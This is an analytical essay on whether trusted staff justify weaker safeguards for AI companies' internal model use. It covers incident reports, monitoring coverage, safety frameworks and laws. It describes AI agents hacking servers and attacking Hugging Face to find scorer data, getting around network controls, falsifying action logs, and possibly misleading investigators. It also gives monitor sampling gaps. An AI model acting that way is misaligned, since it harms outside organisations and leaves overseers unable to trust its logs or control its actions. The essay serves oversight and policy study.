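A defender can fairly say that the most serious cases were security tests, in which staff had asked the models to hack and turned off the filters. OpenAI's follow-up experiments support this point. Giving agents the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside an ExploitGym exercise more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that the automated reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them, but the drop is so large that the safeguards probably help a great deal.

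But the reply undercuts the argument that trusted insiders justify weaker safeguards inside the company. OpenAI's users were reliable, and the company says the missing safeguards accounted for much of the difference. It also says that research work often lacks the protections its products have.

Some of the misconduct occurred outside security tests. On May 8 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried to compromise the shared server to get them. The agent that left the first request for help on May 12 was looking for a file of protein data. The GitHub post came from a machine-learning contest during monitored internal use.

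### Was human error the real cause?

Human error contributed. Anthropic's staff or its supplier left internet access on, and OpenAI had given its agents a shared login. A defender of the claim can say that if better settings would have prevented the harm, the problem was ordinary carelessness, which the company can fix.

That account fits Anthropic's cases but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet on July 9, but the agent got around them through flaws in the shared server. Some of the flaws that agents used in the wider episode were unknown even to the software's maker. Responders had closed one route only days earlier, but agents found others.

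The reply also counts against the claim that expertise makes internal use safe. Both companies employ some of the world's leading specialists in AI and security, yet both made basic errors when setting up tests they knew were dangerous. These errors led to a break-in only because the models exploited them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

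### Was the harm limited?

Hugging Face contained the attack within days, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. No one is known to have suffered physical harm in any of the 2026 cases, and a defender of the claim can count that as evidence that internal use is low risk.

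The harm was limited partly because the agents were mainly looking for information about a scorer. They had enough access to damage Hugging Face's systems, and an agent with another goal might have used that access differently.

Luck may have helped too. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI didn't yet know that its models were involved, so it cannot have stopped them in response to the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

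The outcomes also come from models that were current in spring and summer 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that building and testing models in-house becomes riskier as their abilities increase. A record of small harms from one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, especially when the next is better at hacking.

### What incident reports cannot show

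Incident reports can prove that something happened, but they rarely show how often it happens. To calculate a rate per hour of internal use, an outsider would need to know how many hours agents worked, what share of those hours went to tasks like those in the report, and what share of incidents staff detected. OpenAI withheld some figures on the scale of its tests as trade secrets. If its agents had worked 10 million hours by July 2026, one attack like the one on Hugging Face would be a rate of one per 10 million hours. The rate would be a hundred times lower if they had worked a billion hours, but the published accounts would be the same.

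The detected cases are also not a random sample. Anthropic found its intrusions because it searched for signs of internet access, so its count leaves out any misconduct that stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack from a separate alert and from evidence Hugging Face had collected. Companies that don't search their records may have nothing to report. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This suggests that the well-known cases are not isolated, but it doesn't show how often such incidents occur. In November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described models to reporters as difficult or impossible to contain, but their accounts don't show how often incidents occur either.

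Outside investigators depend on what the company lets them examine. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could study and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the warnings, so the account of what staff saw and did comes from OpenAI alone. METR also said that it made some judgment calls with the aim of keeping other developers willing to invite investigators in.

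METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and three people could read only a tiny part. So they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed the model making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one falsified action, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, and more skillful ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but accountability depends on reliable logs, and the agents had worked out how to falsify some of them.

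## Company rules, monitoring and law

Accountability, the argument's fourth premise, needs more than reliable logs. Each action has to be traceable to a named person, and someone else has to read the logs. That reviewer needs the authority to stop the work, even when a manager wants it to continue. The user also has to expect a penalty that matters to them.

For eleven months, Anthropic's contractor platforms did not log flagged conversations. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off the biological filters also turned off this logging, so nothing suspicious reached a reviewer. Contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. Many of the vendors that hired the contractors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapons-maker that Anthropic plans for.

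The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could check them later. It had a Claude model read every message that people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to find flaws. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The review is good evidence about past use, but it came too late to stop any misuse. The logs could still have deterred contractors if they believed that someone was reading them.

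### When detection comes too late

Deterrence discourages an act by making a person afraid of being caught. Detection limits the damage afterward if someone responds quickly. Prevention makes the act impossible, or at least much harder.

| Harm | What a company can do after finding it | Is detection enough? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks a model for help with a weapon | Cut off access and call the police, probably before the person can build anything | Often |
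| An employee plants a flaw in training code | Remove it and retrain | Yes, if found before staff rely on the new model |
| An agent attacks another organization | Stop the agent and warn the victim | Only partly |
| An employee copies the weights to an outside computer | Prosecute the employee | No |

Once model weights leave a company, nobody can recall them, so only prevention protects them. Prevention is also the only protection against threats that punishment doesn't deter, such as someone using a stolen account, a misaligned model, or an employee who thinks the cause is worth going to prison for.

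In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to end employees' standing access to its model weights. The plans are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). An employee would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key, and would get only temporary access. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for thieves. The plans don't show how much of this Anthropic has built, though it told reporters in 2025 that it had set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW.

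### What the safety frameworks say about insiders

Anthropic's framework has come closest to stating the trusted-insider argument as a rule. Its October 2024 version allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for "sufficiently trusted users" than for the public. It required access controls and monitoring instead of intensive testing of the filters.

In May 2025, the month it first released models under its stricter ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by the standard's security requirements. The requirements had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company feared large numbers of people getting unguarded help with weapons, which was more likely to happen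 through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It judged that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did "not significantly affect the risk level".

One argument for a weaker standard is that insiders are few. This is reasonable if thieves keep the model to themselves, because one more user changes little. But a thief could post the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and anyone could then use the model without safeguards. Anthropic's staff has also grown several-fold since 2023, and its models have become much better at hacking.

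The current version, in force since July 2026, is much stricter about insiders, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Once AI can do the work of a company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer would probably need controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because rivals with weaker protections might then set the pace.

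At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by people and models. It describes goals of this kind as public targets, not hard commitments. Its recommendations for the earlier stages, which concern chemical and biological weapons, deal with people who misuse its products or steal its weights. They include no separate requirement covering employees who misuse an internal model.

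The other large developers address insiders more briefly:

- **OpenAI.** *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes the statement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Models at the framework's Critical level need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them. At the High level below it, OpenAI requires security controls during development but other safeguards only before release.
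- **Google DeepMind.** Its September 2025 framework concentrates on the model. It describes protections for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.
- **Meta.** Its 2025 framework would limit a high-risk model to a core research team, which treats a small number of users as a safeguard. It covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.
- **xAI.** Its 2025 framework claims security that can stop theft by a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state, so it makes no such claim about an employee working for a foreign government.

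METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks and found nine common elements, none specifically about insiders. Eleven frameworks include protection of the weights, which METR defines as keeping them from unauthorized people, but an employee whose job requires the weights is authorized. All twelve include accountability, but METR uses the term to mean oversight of whether the company follows its own policy.

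How well a framework works also depends on who applies it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer likewise make the final decision on the company's risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, can demand an outside review but had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web.

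### What companies monitor

In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, published before the 2026 incidents, Steven Adler argued for monitoring even trusted staff. After reviewing public statements, he advised readers to assume that a company cannot see how its staff use its models unless it says otherwise. Companies use AI to write the security code meant to contain AI, he argued, so a misaligned model could weaken that code while working for an honest engineer. He compared the companies to laboratories that handle pathogens, which monitor air pressure however much they trust their scientists.

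As a minimum, Adler asked companies to log all internal use, analyze the logs and follow up on anything worrying. He expected they would soon need systems that could step in while a model was working. Reviewing logs afterward is cheaper and doesn't slow anyone down, but, as described above, it cannot undo harm already done.

Anthropic has since published the most detail about internal monitoring. In February 2026 it listed automatic review of completed coding sessions, checks on proposed code changes and separate security monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reproduces the share of each kind of internal traffic that an AI monitor reads. The calculation in the last column below assumes that the monitor picks items at random.

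| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Chance it reads at least one of ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Output from models that reason at length in common agent software | All | 100% |
| Other output from models that reason at length and use tools | 5% | 40% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% |
| Other automated traffic that uses tools | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

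The system covers coding agents well but hardly covers ordinary conversation, which makes sense if the main worry is a misaligned agent. An employee who typed a forbidden question into a plain chat window would probably fall into the last row. Even after a hundred such questions, the chance that the monitor had read any of them would be about 2%. Sampling catches people and models that misbehave repeatedly, but it is unlikely to catch someone who needs only one answer.

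A second automatic stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 records a week to human specialists in controlling AI models. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents work around the clock, that is about one record for every 100,000 agent-hours. This ratio somewhat understates the oversight, because the filters are supposed to pick the most suspicious records, but people can correct only the mistakes they see.

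rud.is adds that the monitoring doesn't reach all use of agents and that there are simple ways to turn it off, which Anthropic describes only in the unredacted report. Keeping those details private is sensible. However, Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. If it followed the policy, at least 200 insiders could know how to avoid the monitor. Sharing the full report lets more staff challenge the company's conclusions, but it also makes staff harder to watch, and the trusted-insider argument relies on both kinds of scrutiny.

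After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its approach in ways that limit models more than staff. In August 2026 it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and said it would strengthen monitoring throughout development and apply safeguards earlier (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

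In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of older records then found other unauthorized connections that nobody had noticed. OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure, which shows that somebody was now reading the logs. But the unnoticed connections suggest that earlier claims to have seen no misconduct were weak evidence that none had occurred.

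### Warnings that managers did not act on

When employees report a problem, managers decide what to do about it. A New York Times investigation by Frenkel and colleagues, republished by DT Next, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

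Similar complaints go back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five sources told Reuters, in an investigation carried by NDTV, that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that leaders in such a tense race "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

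OpenAI told the Times that it takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns and needs to move faster. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in protecting against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the program "doing its job". OpenAI did not directly dispute in either reported reply that executives received the warnings. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its account calls for some care, but its reporters saw the emails themselves. The claim that nothing changed afterward comes from the employees.

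Staff at any large company warn about many things, and reporters look for the warnings that came true. Without knowing how many other warnings OpenAI received, nobody can tell whether executives ignored an obvious danger or misjudged one concern among hundreds. But the reported reason for continuing the tests was a release date. The staff noticed the problem and reported it, as experts are expected to under the trusted-insider argument, but they had no authority to stop the tests.

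Anthropic has fairly strong written rules for reporting suspected breaches of its policy. Staff can report anonymously, and the company promises to investigate, protect them from retaliation and brief its board every quarter. If a report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, a board member must be among those who can receive it. However, these rules cover breaches, and an employee could have a good safety concern about something the policy allows.

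Outsiders have less power to find out about such warnings. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations, members of the US Congress asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists this question among those Anthropic did not fully answer.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, have nearly identical text on internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its protections before using a model "extensively" internally, and send the state a summary of the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

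The EU's AI Act doesn't say explicitly whether its duties for the most powerful models apply to internal use. But the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, counts a developer's own use of a model as use. It also requires protection against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the model itself. Meta declined to sign the code.

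| Rule | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Weakness on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | "Extensively" has no definition; no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Has the same two gaps, and doesn't protect whistleblowers |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Binds only companies that sign; detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market |

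Kwon and Casper identify most of the weaknesses in the two state laws, though they also credit SB 53 with protecting some whistleblowers. The laws require a company to describe its precautions and then follow its description, but they set no minimum standard. A developer could in principle comply by writing that it relies mainly on vetted staff and then vetting them. The fines under SB 53 are also small, at up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. The laws matter more because they put a company's claims in writing, so employees and state officials can compare them with what the company does.

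The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the research group behind *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, proposed a fuller report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Besides the counts of people with access, a developer would tell regulators the following:

- how it checks people before hiring them for high-risk roles, and how many it flagged in the period
- every security violation, whether or not anyone meant harm
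- whether it logs all use of internal models and searches the logs for unusual patterns
- which actions need more than one person's approval
- how staff can report a recruiter or a threat in confidence
- the results of tests in which specialists play a malicious insider, including one with a foreign government's help

The developer would also set out the best arguments against its conclusion and explain anything it left out. If events disproved its case, it would have 14 days to write a new one. The institute acknowledges that reporting does not replace technical safeguards, and that the value of reporting depends on regulators being able to judge the reports. A company could still honestly report weak controls and face no consequence.

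### When the argument would hold for one system

No developer has shown that the argument holds for everything its staff do with unreleased models. It could hold for a single system. Take a helpful-only model that a company uses to test for dangerous biology. Four conditions would make low risk a reasonable conclusion:

1. **A short access list.** It names every person, contractor, software account and agent that can reach the model, and the company removes anyone who has stopped using it. Nobody can add a name alone, including the chief executive.
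2. **Two-person approval.** A second person, who answers to a different manager, approves anything the company could not reverse, such as copying the weights or connecting the model to the internet. The approver has time to read the request and suffers no penalty for refusing.
3. **Reviewed logs.** The system records every session where its users cannot edit or turn off the record. With so few users, people can read a large share of the logs instead of a sample, and a reader who sees something wrong can stop the work without asking the project's manager.
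4. **Limits on the model.** It runs under its own restricted account, on a network that someone has checked is closed, and a person watches long tasks.

Invented figures can illustrate how much each condition contributes. Suppose 20 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning malicious in a year. If the second approver passes one bad request in ten without looking, the yearly chance of serious misuse is about 1 in 5,000. Suppose the model performs 10,000 tasks a year and does something seriously forbidden once in 100,000 tasks. Without limits on the model, the yearly chance of such an act is about 10%. If limits contain 99 of every 100 such acts, the yearly chance of a harmful one falls to about 1 in 1,000, still five times the risk from the staff.

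In that example, if both kinds of act did equal harm, making all 20 people perfectly honest would remove only about a sixth of the remaining risk.

The model most engineers use to write code could not meet these conditions. A developer could still apply them to the weights, the training code and model versions that don't refuse requests, and give the coding model less access. It could then test the controls by asking a few trusted employees to try to copy a fake set of weights and counting how often anyone noticed.
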